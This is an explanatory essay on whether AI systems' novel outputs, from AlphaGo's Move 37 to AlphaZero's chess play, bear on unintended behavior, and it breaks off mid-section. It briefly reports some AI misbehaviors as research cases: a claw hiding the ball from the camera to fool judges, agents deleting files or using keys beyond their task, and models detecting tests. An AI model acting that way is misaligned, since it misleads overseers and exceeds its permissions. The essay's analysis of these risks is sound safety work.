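# Novel Moves and Discoveries by AI, from AlphaGo to AlphaEvolve, as Evidence about Unintended Behavior

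## What new outputs could show about unintended behavior

Since 2016, artificial intelligence (AI) systems have produced algorithms, mathematical proofs and board game moves that appear in no human record. Well-known cases range from AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol that year, to AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system that searches for better algorithms by having language models rewrite code. Newer systems work as agents that carry out long tasks on their own, with files, software tools and network connections. These cases interest AI safety researchers because a system that finds solutions its designers did not foresee might also act in ways they did not want.

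Researchers disagree about whether that worry should grow as systems improve. On the hopeful view, a large language model's good behavior should hold because the model learns from a sizeable part of the internet before its developers train it to be helpful, so few of the inputs it later receives are wholly foreign to it. Millidge (2024) points out in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* that people also write about their values constantly, which gives a model ample data to learn them from. The worried view is that a capable model creates unfamiliar situations through its own new plans. Gillen and Barnett (2024) argue in *Misalignment and Catastrophe* that a system working on a hard new problem considers courses of action unlike any that training rewarded or penalized, so its training does not determine how it will judge them.

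The dispute grew out of a comparison with natural selection that is central to Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). In this comparison, selection shaped human ancestors for reproductive success, but once their descendants could invent things, they invented contraception. Critics answer that natural selection is too unlike the training of an AI system for the comparison to be strong evidence.

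### New outputs and unfamiliar inputs

The hopeful view is about input novelty, which means that a system meets a situation unlike those in its training. The famous cases are known for output novelty, which means that a system produces something absent from the human record, or very unlikely under a model of human behavior.

New outputs and unfamiliar situations can occur separately. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee, which hardly any professional would have played, came in an ordinary kind of game on a standard board. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a small experiment that shows the reverse. An agent moves about a grid, gaining a point for each apple and losing one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but destroy a monster on contact. The researchers trained the agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters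 are almost always around, and then let it run for 200. After the first 25 steps, the agent had often destroyed every monster, a situation it had rarely met in training. Its moves were still ordinary steps on the grid, but it kept collecting the now useless shields and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on full-length episodes.

That experiment partly supports both sides. The agent's own success produced the unfamiliar situation, an effect that Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, calls a self-generated distribution shift. But broader training removed the problem. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had already encountered grids without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

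It is much harder to say which inputs are unfamiliar to a model trained on the internet. The usual term, "out-of-distribution", assumes a single body of training data to compare against. Language models are trained in several stages on different data, so *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) defines the term separately for each stage. An input x is out-of-distribution for stage k if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for instance if its probability p_k(x) falls below a threshold τ_k. This matters if it holds for at least one stage relevant to the task. The definition exposes a gap in the hopeful view, because a model may have read thousands of pages about network administration in its first stage of training but never have held an administrator's password in the later stage that shaped its conduct.

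It is also difficult to check whether an input is unfamiliar to a model, because the pretraining data of commercial models are mostly closed to outsiders. To get inputs that were certainly unfamiliar, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) had to train a small model from scratch on simple, correctly spelled stories and then give it text with typing errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a large model's good results on a test may only mean that the test resembles the training data. It also notes that in interactive use, a model's inputs depend on its own earlier actions. The shield-collecting agent had the same problem on a smaller scale.

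Unfamiliarity also comes in degrees. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment in which extra training on "aligned" or "misaligned" documents changed a model's behavior on tests close to that material. The choice of documents made almost no difference on ordinary chat tests or on tests where the model worked as an agent. The experiment covered one training method, and others may generalize further, but the result is a reason to ask how far an input is from the training data before expecting good behavior to hold.

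Output novelty also needs measuring, and there are three ways to do it. The first is to estimate how probable an output is under a model of human choices. This works well in games, where a program trained on human play can assign a probability to every legal move. The second is to search the record of earlier work for the output, and the third is to compare the result with the best that anyone has achieved.

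An output can be new in one of these three senses but not in another. A beginner's pointless stone on the edge of a Go board is very improbable under a model of expert play, but plenty of old games contain such moves, and none is any good. A position in the middle of a Go game has usually never occurred before, so even the most obvious reply to it is absent from the records of past games. A new record for the number of known digits of pi beats every earlier result, but it may take only a familiar formula and a bigger computer.

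Research on text shows that novelty and quality can differ widely. A common measure of novelty counts n-grams, runs of n consecutive words, that do not occur in a model's training data. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 8,618 judgments from expert writers on passages by people and by language models. The experts tended to find passages with more new n-grams more creative, but they did not judge about 91 percent of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty to be creative. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) addresses this gap by taking the harmonic mean of originality and a separate quality score. A text with originality 0.9 and quality 0.1 then scores 0.18, compared with 0.5 under a plain average.

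Of the three measures, low probability under a model of human choices is arguably the most informative for safety, because it identifies actions that a human supervisor would not have predicted and so could not have approved or forbidden in advance. A record-breaking result reached by predictable steps is less of a problem.

### Four kinds of unintended behavior

Designers of a search program usually want new outputs, so novelty alone is not a fault. Unintended behavior is behavior the designers did not want, and it comes in four kinds.

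- An error is a plain failure of competence. Shah and colleagues turned the view of an agent upside down in a simulated 3D world that it had learned to navigate, and it got stuck near the top of the map.
- Specification gaming is scoring well on the stated measure while missing its purpose; many writers call it reward hacking. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, recall a system with the task of grasping a ball with a claw, which learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera so that human judges thought it had succeeded.
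- An out-of-scope action affects something outside the task the system was given. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* mentions agents that, on difficult tasks, deleted files or used access keys they should have left alone.
- Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit of a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. An early demonstration comes from Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, whose agent earned rewards for opening boxes, each of which took one key. Boxes outnumbered keys in training. When keys outnumbered boxes, the agent kept gathering keys it had no use for.

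A single incident can involve more than one kind of unintended behavior. For example, a coding agent that rewrites the tests it is supposed to pass, in a folder outside its task, has both gamed its specification and acted out of scope.

Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization differ in whether the reward was correct. The claw case was specification gaming because the human judges rewarded the wrong thing. The key case was goal misgeneralization because the agent learned something its designers didn't intend even though the reward was correct throughout. Goal misgeneralization also differs from error because the system keeps its skill. Shah and colleagues require that the system could do the intended task in the new setting with a little further tuning, but that its behavior fits some other goal. They do not require it to have anything like a desire, or any inner representation of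 the goal.

A capable system pursuing the wrong goal can do more damage than an incapable one. In the same 3D world, the agent had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following and collected negative rewards that it would have avoided by standing still. Ngo and colleagues argue that when a system plans by predicting the results of its actions and then scoring them, better predictions should reduce its errors. But if the scoring is off, better predictions also make the system more effective at reaching the wrong goal. A fall in errors as systems improve therefore doesn't show that goal misgeneralization is falling too.

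### When a clean case counts as evidence

If a system produces something new and nobody reports misbehavior, that is evidence against a link between novelty and misbehavior only if misbehavior was possible and observers could have seen it. This is because evidence favors one hypothesis over another to the extent that it is more probable under the first than under the second. The ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the evidence favors the first.

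An example with invented numbers makes this concrete. On a pessimistic hypothesis, each case of output novelty brings misbehavior with probability 0.5. On an optimistic hypothesis the probability is 0.05. A clean case then has probability 0.5 if the pessimist is right and 0.95 if the optimist is right, so it favors the optimist by

0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9.

Each clean case favors the optimistic hypothesis by a factor of 1.9, so five independent ones favor it by 1.9 to the fifth power, or about 25. Someone who began with even odds would then give the hypothesis a probability of about 96 percent, and someone who began at nine to one against it would give it about 73 percent.

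If the misbehavior was impossible, a clean case has probability 1 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 no matter how many cases there are.

Poor visibility has a similar effect. If observers would notice only one instance of misbehavior in five, a case will look clean with probability 0.9 on the pessimistic hypothesis and 0.99 on the optimistic one. The ratio drops to 1.1, and five such cases together favor the optimistic hypothesis by a factor of only about 1.6. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. Sober gives the example of a fishing net with a wide mesh, which brings up only large fish, whatever else lives in the lake. A less obvious problem is that a model may be able to tell when it is being tested, so observers may see everything it does in a test and still learn little about how it behaves elsewhere. According to OpenAI, this kind of awareness has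 already influenced the results of tests of model behavior.

The figure of 25 also depends on the five cases being independent. Five results from one program, on similar problems and with the same scoring code, may be closer to a single case. If one clean run guarantees that the other four are clean, the ratio stays at 1.9.

Carlsmith complains in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that people who worry about AI tend to learn from the bad incidents and not from the good ones. Carlsmith is right in principle, because if misbehavior would have supported the pessimist, its absence has to support the optimist at least a little. But the amounts are unequal. With the numbers above, one instance of misbehavior favors the pessimist by a factor of 0.5/0.05 = 10, and it takes four clean cases to outweigh it.

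The imbalance gets much worse when both views predict that the misbehavior is rare. Suppose the pessimist puts its probability at 0.05 and the optimist at 0.005. One bad case still favors the pessimist tenfold, but five clean ones now favor the optimist by a factor of only about 1.26. A short clean record is therefore weak evidence about conduct that would be disastrous but seldom occurs. This fits Sober's reading of the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which is that such absence is typically some evidence, but not very much. *Objective Evidence and Absence* (Strevens, 2008) reports this reading and then disputes it.

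The same case can be evidence about one kind of unintended behavior but not another. Much depends on the action space, the set of things a system can do. A chess program's action space is closed because its designers have listed every legal move. The program can blunder, so its games are evidence about error. But it cannot delete a file, so even a million clean games leave the ratio for out-of-scope action at 1. Specification gaming requires a gap between the purpose of a task and the evaluator, the code or rule that scores the output. When the purpose is to win at chess and the evaluator checks for checkmate, there is hardly any gap to exploit.

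Goal misgeneralization is the hardest of the four to test for. As long as boxes outnumber keys, an agent that pursues keys behaves the same as one that pursues open boxes, however many clean runs we observe. Distinguishing them requires a room with more keys than boxes. Without one, an agent could even find an ingenious and highly novel route to the keys, and the ratio would still be 1.

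## AlphaGo in 2016: the moves against Lee Sedol

The oldest well-known case is AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go from DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google. In March 2016 it played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, and won four of them. AlphaGo used the same method to choose Move 37 in game 2 and to choose its moves in game 4, where it misjudged a position and lost.

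In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. At the end, each player counts their stones on the board plus the empty points they surround, and the higher total wins. White gets 7.5 extra points, called komi, for moving second.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) estimates that a player has about 250 legal moves each turn and that a game lasts about 150 moves. That gives 250 to the power of 150 possible sequences, a 360-digit number and far too many for any computer to check. AlphaGo concentrates on a few promising moves in each position and looks a limited number of moves ahead before estimating who will win.

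### Learning from people, then from self-play

AlphaGo narrows its choice of moves with a policy network, a neural network that takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. Silver and colleagues first trained it to imitate people, using about 30 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an internet server. This stage of training made the move the human had played more probable and did not take winning into account. On positions held back from training, the network's top choice matched the human's move 57 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier system.

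AlphaGo then trained through self-play, learning from games against itself. A copy of the policy network played about 1.3 million games in a day against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The only training signal was the result, scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After each batch of games, training made the winners' moves more probable and the losers' moves less probable. The improved copy won more than 80 percent of its games against the original network, which had been trained by imitation.

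The last component is the value network, which predicts the result from a position as a number v between −1 and 1. The chance of winning is (1 + v)/2, so 0 means even chances and 0.4 means 70 percent. The researchers first trained the network on complete human games, in which neighboring positions differ by one stone but share the same result, and it memorized the results. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. They then generated more than 30 million games by self-play and trained it on one position from each, which brought both errors to about 0.23.

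The way the researchers generated those games probably mattered for AlphaGo's later surprises. The imitating network played the first part of each game. The program then made one random legal move, and the improved network played out the rest for both sides. The researchers kept only the position right after the random move. The value network therefore learned from millions of positions that few experts would have created, each paired with the result of strong play from that point.

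### How the search can settle on an unlikely move

AlphaGo combines these networks in a tree search, looking ahead through possible continuations before it chooses a move. It runs many short simulations, each following the most promising moves from the current position to the edge of what the search has explored. From that position, the value network forecasts the outcome of the game, and a much faster and cruder policy plays the game to the end. AlphaGo averages the forecast and the result, then updates its records for every move along the path.

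At each step, the simulation follows the move with the highest score:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

- s is the position and a is a legal move in it.
- Q(s, a) is the average evaluation from all simulations that have gone through that move, on the scale from −1 to 1.
- P(s, a) is the prior, the probability that the policy network gives the move before any search.
- N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have gone through the move, called its visits, and N(s) is the total for all moves in the position.
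- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. It was 5 in the version that Silver and colleagues describe, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015.

Everything after the plus sign is an exploration bonus. It is large for moves that people would probably play, shrinks as the search visits a move more often, and slowly grows while the search visits other moves instead. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

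The priors come from the network that imitates human players. The self-play version is a stronger player, but AlphaGo did worse when its search used that version's probabilities. The researchers presume that this is because people consider a wide range of promising moves, whereas self-play training concentrates on a single best one. The moves people tend to play therefore largely determine where the search looks first, and its evaluation of those moves depends heavily on a value network that learned from self-play.

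This is how a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 can win out. Suppose the search has made 100,000 visits to a position and none to that move. Its bonus is

5 × 0.0001 × √100,000 / (1 + 0) ≈ 0.16.

If the unlikely move's value counts as 0 until its first visit, its score equals its bonus, 0.16. Suppose the favorite has a prior of 0.5, 60,000 visits and an average value of 0.10, which means a 55 percent chance of winning. Its bonus has shrunk to about 0.01, so its score is about 0.11. The next simulation goes to the unlikely move unless a third move scores higher.

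If that simulation returns an evaluation of −0.1, the move's score drops to about −0.02, and the search will not return to it until the position has had more than 600,000 visits. If the evaluation is 0.3, the score rises to 0.38 and the search returns to the move immediately. By the time the move has 10,000 visits, its bonus is below 0.0001, so only its average value can keep it ahead. AlphaGo will play the move only if that value stays high long enough for it to overtake the favorite's 60,000 visits.

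These numbers are illustrative, and the version that played Lee may have used other settings, but they show that the search can also miss moves. Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, found nothing in the published method to guarantee that every legal move is evaluated at least once. This is a minor problem in the current position, because AlphaGo searched about 60,000 positions a second, according to DeepMind, and a neglected move's bonus keeps growing. But a position several moves ahead may get only 400 visits, which would give the same unlikely move a bonus of just 0.01.

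### Move 37 of game 2

On move 37 of game 2, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side facing the center, to press it toward the edge. Shoulder hits are common, but professionals usually played them on the fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played on the fifth, which conventional teaching held gives the opponent too much territory along the edge.

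The professionals' first reaction was disbelief. Michael Redmond, who holds the top rank of 9 dan and was commentating in English, put the stone on the demonstration board and then moved it, as if he had been given the wrong coordinates. Lee took about 15 minutes to reply. Both men later called the move creative. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that, until he saw it, he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities.

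Analysis by later programs largely supports AlphaGo's choice. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) analyzes the game with KataGo, a stronger open-source program. KataGo would have played one other exchange first, then the same shoulder hit. The move was good, but it did not decide the game. KataGo's estimate of who is ahead hardly changes around it, and Lee's reply was sound.

The estimate that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37 comes from DeepMind. Google announced the figure after the match, based on its data. A later quotation at Google Arts & Culture attributes it to AlphaGo's own calculations, which suggests it came from the policy network. It is therefore a model's prediction of human play, not a count of past games. Silver and colleagues report how often the network's top choice matched the human move, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy on moves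 it rates as very unlikely. The network also learned mostly from strong amateurs, and professionals may play differently.

About 325 points were still empty, so the network rated the move about 30 times less likely than if it had been picked at random from those points. The network probably rated many pointless moves just as low, but this one was good. The move was improbable only by the standard of human play in 2016. A recent KataGo network gives it a probability of about 25 percent before any search.

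Bailey argues that AlphaGo's high rating of the move came from self-play, because the fast policy that plays games out had learned only from human games. That leaves the value network, which was trained on self-play games, as the likely source. This is plausible, but the playouts could also have contributed, since they can reach a good result from a position that the fast policy would never have chosen. Training involved a good deal of chance, and Bailey adds that a second AlphaGo trained in the same way might not have played the move.

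None of this was unintended behavior, because DeepMind wanted strong moves that it couldn't have specified in advance, and AlphaGo played one. The move also couldn't have revealed much of a tendency to misbehave, since AlphaGo could only name a legal move, pass or resign. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* notes that Aja Huang, a member of the DeepMind team, transferred the moves to and from the real board.

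### Move 78 of game 4

In Game 4, Lee, playing White, took territory along the edges early and then invaded the large area AlphaGo was building at the top and in the center. The commentators had begun to think he was losing when he played move 78, a wedge between AlphaGo's stones in the middle of the board. Google gives this move the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human, so by DeepMind's measure Lee's best move was as unusual as AlphaGo's.

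AlphaGo's mistake came immediately afterward, at move 79, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016). In NPR's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis says the value network put AlphaGo's chance of winning at around 70 percent at move 79 (0.4 on the scale from −1 to 1), and that this estimate "dived" only at move 87. AlphaGo played a series of very bad moves from move 87 to move 101 and resigned at move 180.

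Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reports that Redmond went through the game carefully and became convinced that the wedge at move 78 did not work. If he was right, AlphaGo had a good reply and failed to find it. The 70 percent estimate might then have been reasonable just before move 79 and badly wrong just after it.

Part of the reason is probably that AlphaGo gave the wedge a low prior probability. In the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a strong British amateur recalls an interview in which Hassabis put that probability at less than 1 in 10,000, and infers that few simulations had explored the move beforehand. This fits AlphaGo's search method, which reuses the part of the search tree that follows the opponent's move. AlphaGo therefore has a head start on its reply to an expected move, but it had almost none after the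 wedge.

That can't be the whole explanation, because AlphaGo could still search for a reply once the wedge was on the board. The search must have missed or misjudged something later in the sequence. DeepMind's researchers later suggested that the refutation may have been too deep in the tree for the search to reach, or that the value network may have seen too few similar positions in training. On the second account, Lee's new move gave AlphaGo an unfamiliar input.

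The bad moves after move 87 have a likely explanation too. A program that learned only from wins and losses rates a 3-point loss no better than a 30-point loss. When every sensible move looks losing, it can rate a move that wins only if the opponent blunders slightly higher than a solid one, even if the move gives away points against a correct reply. Go players had seen this in earlier programs that used similar searches.

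The collapse was an error. It was not specification gaming, because AlphaGo's measure of success was winning, and it lost the game because of the mistake. As far as anyone can tell, it was not goal misgeneralization either, since no one has proposed another goal that moves 79 to 101 served well. AlphaGo could not have taken an out-of-scope action.

DeepMind had seen little sign of the weakness beforehand. The version that Silver and colleagues describe won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It beat Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games but lost two of five faster, informal ones. NPR reports that AlphaGo's programmers acknowledged they were not good enough at Go to test its weaknesses themselves. After the loss, DeepMind commented in beSUCCESS that weaknesses are hard to find "from internal evaluations alone". Lee found weaknesses within four games, and Janjevic (2016) reports in *Lee scores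 first victory against AlphaGo* that he credited his win to finding them.

A flaw can go undetected for hundreds of games. Suppose a program always loses from a certain kind of position, but its usual opponents bring that position about only once in 1,000 games. The chance that it would never occur in 495 games is 0.999 to the power of 495, or about 61 percent. A strong player who is looking for the position may need only a few attempts. DeepMind said later in 2016 that it had fixed the problem from game 4, but researchers went on to find other weaknesses in even stronger Go programs.

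### Winning by a little

Some of AlphaGo's other odd moves only looked like errors. In game 2, commentators took move 167 for a blatant mistake because it seemed to give Lee a fighting chance, but AlphaGo won. The professional Go player An Younggil suggested that such slack-looking moves might be better understood as a declaration of victory.

This is because AlphaGo maximized its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. Suppose Black must choose between two moves. The numbers here are invented, but one of AlphaGo's creators gave a similar example at the time.

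| | Bold move | Safe move |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 80% | 99% |
| Margin if Black wins | 19.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Margin if Black loses | 10.5 points | 10.5 points |
| Average margin | +13.5 points | +1.4 points |
| Average reward (+1 or −1) | 0.60 | 0.98 |

AlphaGo's reward favors the safe move, even though the bold move has an average margin about 12 points larger. A spectator who judges moves by the territory they gain would see the safe move as a waste.

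People do something similar when they protect a lead, but they usually can't tell as precisely how safe it is. According to Hassabis, AlphaGo estimated that it was more likely to win game 2 from about the middle of the game, when the professional commentators still couldn't say who was ahead.

AlphaGo surprised its makers while faithfully pursuing its stated goal. This was not unintended behavior, because failing to predict a move is different from not wanting it. Silver and colleagues describe self-play as adjusting the policy toward "the correct goal of winning games". If asked beforehand, they would presumably have accepted a win by 1.5 points.

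The same moves could count as unintended in a program with another purpose. If a Go school wanted a program to show students how to get the most out of every position, but its developers rewarded it only for winning, the slack moves would be specification gaming, because they would earn full reward while teaching the wrong lesson. Deciding whether a surprising strategy is a fault therefore requires comparing the stated goal with what the designers wanted.

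AlphaGo was trained to win, but it had learned something slightly narrower, because its value network had trained only on games with a komi of 7.5 points. Silver and colleagues kept that komi for this reason even when they gave weaker programs extra stones as a handicap. If White finishes 5 points behind on the board, it wins by 2.5 points with a komi of 7.5 but loses by 4.5 with a komi of 0.5. In a game with the smaller komi, the value network would probably have steered AlphaGo skillfully toward such positions, although the fast playouts could have corrected for this if they counted the score properly. That would have been a mild case of goal misgeneralization. The match against Lee used a komi of 7.5, so it could not have shown whether this would happen.

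## AlphaZero from 2017: strategies learned without human games

AlphaGo learned from human games before it trained by self-play, but its successors learned without them. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and beat an earlier version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. In December of that year, DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which uses a more general form of the same method to learn chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), with a separately trained network for each game.

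These programs are a cleaner test than AlphaGo of whether novelty brings misbehavior. Optimism about language models relies on what they absorb from human writing, and AlphaZero absorbed nothing comparable. It still found strategies that impressed world champions, and the published accounts of its matches describe a few lost games but no misbehavior.

### The training loop

AlphaZero uses one neural network, whereas AlphaGo used several. For any position, the network produces a list of move probabilities and a forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The program improves both the probabilities and the forecast by playing against itself (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

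The network starts with random settings, so its first games are close to random. Before each move, the program runs a tree search of 800 simulations, using p to decide where to look and v to judge the positions it reaches. Each move's share of the search visits becomes its probability in a new list, π, and the program draws its move at random from π. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z, and the adjusted network plays the next games.

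This works because the search usually chooses better moves than the network alone. By imitating the search, the network learns in one step some of what took 800 simulations to find, and the next search can start from the improved network.

The training process measures the network's mistakes with a single number, the loss, and tries to make it small:

loss = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

- (z − v)² is the squared error of the forecast. It is 0 if the network predicted the result exactly and 4 if it was certain of a win and lost.
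- −πᵀ log p measures how badly the network's move probabilities match those from the search. To calculate it, multiply each move's π by the logarithm of its p, add up the products and change the sign.
- c‖θ‖² is a small penalty on the size of the network's settings, θ. It discourages extreme values, which helps to prevent the kind of memorizing that troubled AlphaGo's value network. The constant c sets its strength.

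Suppose a position has three legal moves and the network gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The search then visits them 200, 560 and 40 times, so π is 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The mismatch term is 1.33, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.75 if the network's probabilities equaled π. If the network's forecast was 0.2 and the player to move lost, the forecast error adds (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. Training would make the second move more probable and lower the forecast for similar positions.

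AlphaZero's search starts from move probabilities learned from its own earlier searches, so a move that the network once rated as unlikely can become its first choice. AlphaGo's search always started from probabilities that imitated human play, however strong the program became. AlphaZero also adds random noise to the probabilities at the start of each training search, so it occasionally tries unlikely moves.

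AlphaZero differs from AlphaGo Zero in a few details. AlphaGo Zero generated all its training games with its best version until a newer one won 55 percent of the games against it, whereas AlphaZero always uses the latest network. AlphaGo Zero also estimated the chance of winning, but chess has draws, so AlphaZero estimates the average result instead.

The chess network trained for nine hours, in 700,000 rounds of adjustment on 4,096 positions each. In that time, AlphaZero played 44 million games on 5,000 of Google's specialized chips, while another 64 trained the network. It overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours. A single chip would have needed more than two years to play the games from those four hours.

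### Two matches against Stockfish

In the first match, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. McGourty (2018) recalls in *AlphaZero really is that good* that chess enthusiasts objected to the conditions. Stockfish had little memory for storing positions it had already analyzed and ran on an unusual number of processor cores. Both programs also had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time on easy moves for hard ones.

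DeepMind answered with a much larger match of 1,000 games. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and that Stockfish ran on 44 cores, as in the computer chess championship it had won in 2016. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong library of opening moves.

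With each draw counted as half a point, AlphaZero won 64 percent of the points in the first match and 57 percent in the second. The critics may therefore have been right that the original conditions exaggerated its lead, but wrong if they expected Stockfish to win a fair match. The hardware remains hard to compare because AlphaZero used four of Google's chips and Stockfish used none. According to McGourty, AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time and lost only when it had a thirtieth.

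AlphaZero did this while examining about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Stockfish at that time evaluated positions with formulas that people had written and tuned. AlphaZero's network had to be far better than those formulas at selecting which positions to examine.

### Sacrifices, edge pawns and trapped pieces

Chess players usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. AlphaZero often gave up points early for advantages that helped it much later. It also kept its pieces mobile while restricting its opponent's, and tended to advance the pawns at the edges of the board.

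One game from the first match, with AlphaZero playing White, combines all of this. By move 8 AlphaZero was a pawn down. Between moves 31 and 42 it pushed its pawn on the h-file, the right-hand edge from White's side, to within two squares of the far end, where the pawn hemmed in Stockfish's king. On move 44 Stockfish's queen took another pawn. AlphaZero immediately attacked the queen with a rook, and the queen retreated to the corner next to its king. On move 47 AlphaZero gave up a rook for a knight, and two moves later it used its other rook to block the diagonal leading out of the corner.

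AlphaZero now had 21 points to Stockfish's 25 by the usual count. But Stockfish's queen, worth 9 of those points, could not move without being lost for a rook or less. Stockfish moved its pawns and rooks for a while, then gave up the queen for the blocking rook on move 56. AlphaZero won four moves later. Anyone judging by points would have thought AlphaZero was losing, much as commentators misjudged AlphaGo's moves that looked slack.

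AlphaZero sometimes advanced its edge pawn earlier. In another game from the match, it pushed its h-pawn on moves 18 and 19. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) also points to AlphaZero's pawn advances on both edges of the board, citing *Game Changer*, a book on AlphaZero by the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan.

Strong human players had long used many of AlphaZero's strategies, such as pushing the h-pawn to attack the king and giving up pawns for lasting pressure. The former world champion Garry Kasparov said AlphaZero's dynamic style was much like his own. Sadler compared studying its games to finding the secret notebooks of a great player from the past. AlphaZero also rediscovered each of the 12 most common human openings during self-play.

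AlphaZero was more novel in how far it took these ideas and how it combined them. Sadler counted seven pawn sacrifices in a single game from the rematch. In shogi, the champion Yoshiharu Habu noted that AlphaZero moved its king to the center of the board, against established theory. Whether this is output novelty depends partly on what one compares, because most of the separate ideas appear in old games but some of the plans built from them apparently do not.

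### Human ideas inside the network

The overlap with human chess extends to the network's internal workings. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether the network represented ideas that people use, such as king safety or a threat of checkmate. They calculated a value for each idea in positions from human games, using parts of Stockfish's scoring formula and 116 definitions of their own. They then trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum, to predict that value from activity in one layer of the network.

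If a probe predicts well on new positions, the layer holds the information in an easily readable form. The researchers repeated the test for every layer at many stages of training. They compared the results with probes that used the raw board or an untrained network, to check that the information came from training.

Many human chess concepts could be decoded from the trained network, although it had never seen a human game. They tended to emerge after about 32,000 of the experiment's million training steps. The researchers also fitted a model that predicted AlphaZero's forecasts from only the difference in the number of each kind of piece. After 128,000 steps, the piece values implied by this model were close to the conventional ones. These values are compatible with AlphaZero's sacrifices because they are averages over many positions, and the search finds exceptions in particular positions.

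Before seeing the other results, former world champion Vladimir Kramnik studied games between versions of the program from different stages of training and came to a similar view of the order in which it learned. He thought the version from step 16,000 lost to the one from step 32,000 because it misjudged the value of pieces, while differences between later versions had more to do with king safety.

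In one respect, AlphaZero's opening play developed in the opposite direction from human play. AlphaZero began by giving all 20 possible first moves about equal probability, an entropy of 4.32 bits, and narrowed them down to 2.86 bits, equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. Recorded human play started with one favorite first move and gradually broadened, from 0.33 bits before 1800 to 1.87 by the end of the twentieth century.

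Chance also affected what AlphaZero preferred. McGourty reports that its most popular training position came from the Berlin Defense, which Kramnik had prepared for his 2000 match against Kasparov, and suggests that Kramnik had found the "Holy Grail of chess". But when McGrath and colleagues trained the system four times, only two of the networks favored the Berlin move, giving it a probability of about 90 percent. The other two gave it less than 8 percent and strongly preferred the main alternative. Many experts consider the two moves equally good, so a single training run can make an arbitrary preference look like a discovery.

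A probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Much of the later layers' activity also matched none of the listed human ideas, so it could have included something people did not know.

### Teaching new ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero that they had not named in advance. They started from positions in which two late versions of the program disagreed about the best move, because these were likely to involve something it had learned late in training. In each position, they compared the line of play that the search selected with lines it had rejected.

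They represented an idea, or concept, as a direction in the network's activity. If z⁺ is the activity at some point in the preferred line and z⁻ the activity at the same point in a rejected one, the direction w has to satisfy

w · z⁺ ≥ w · z⁻

at every point in the lines. In other words, the concept has to be at least as strong in the preferred line throughout. Many directions can meet that condition, so the researchers looked for one that used as little of the network's activity as possible. They reversed the inequality for concepts that a good plan avoids.

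The researchers tested the directions they found by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the corresponding concept and checking whether it then did better on new positions of the same kind. This test eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They removed 27.1 percent of the remainder because patterns from human games could represent those concepts just as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

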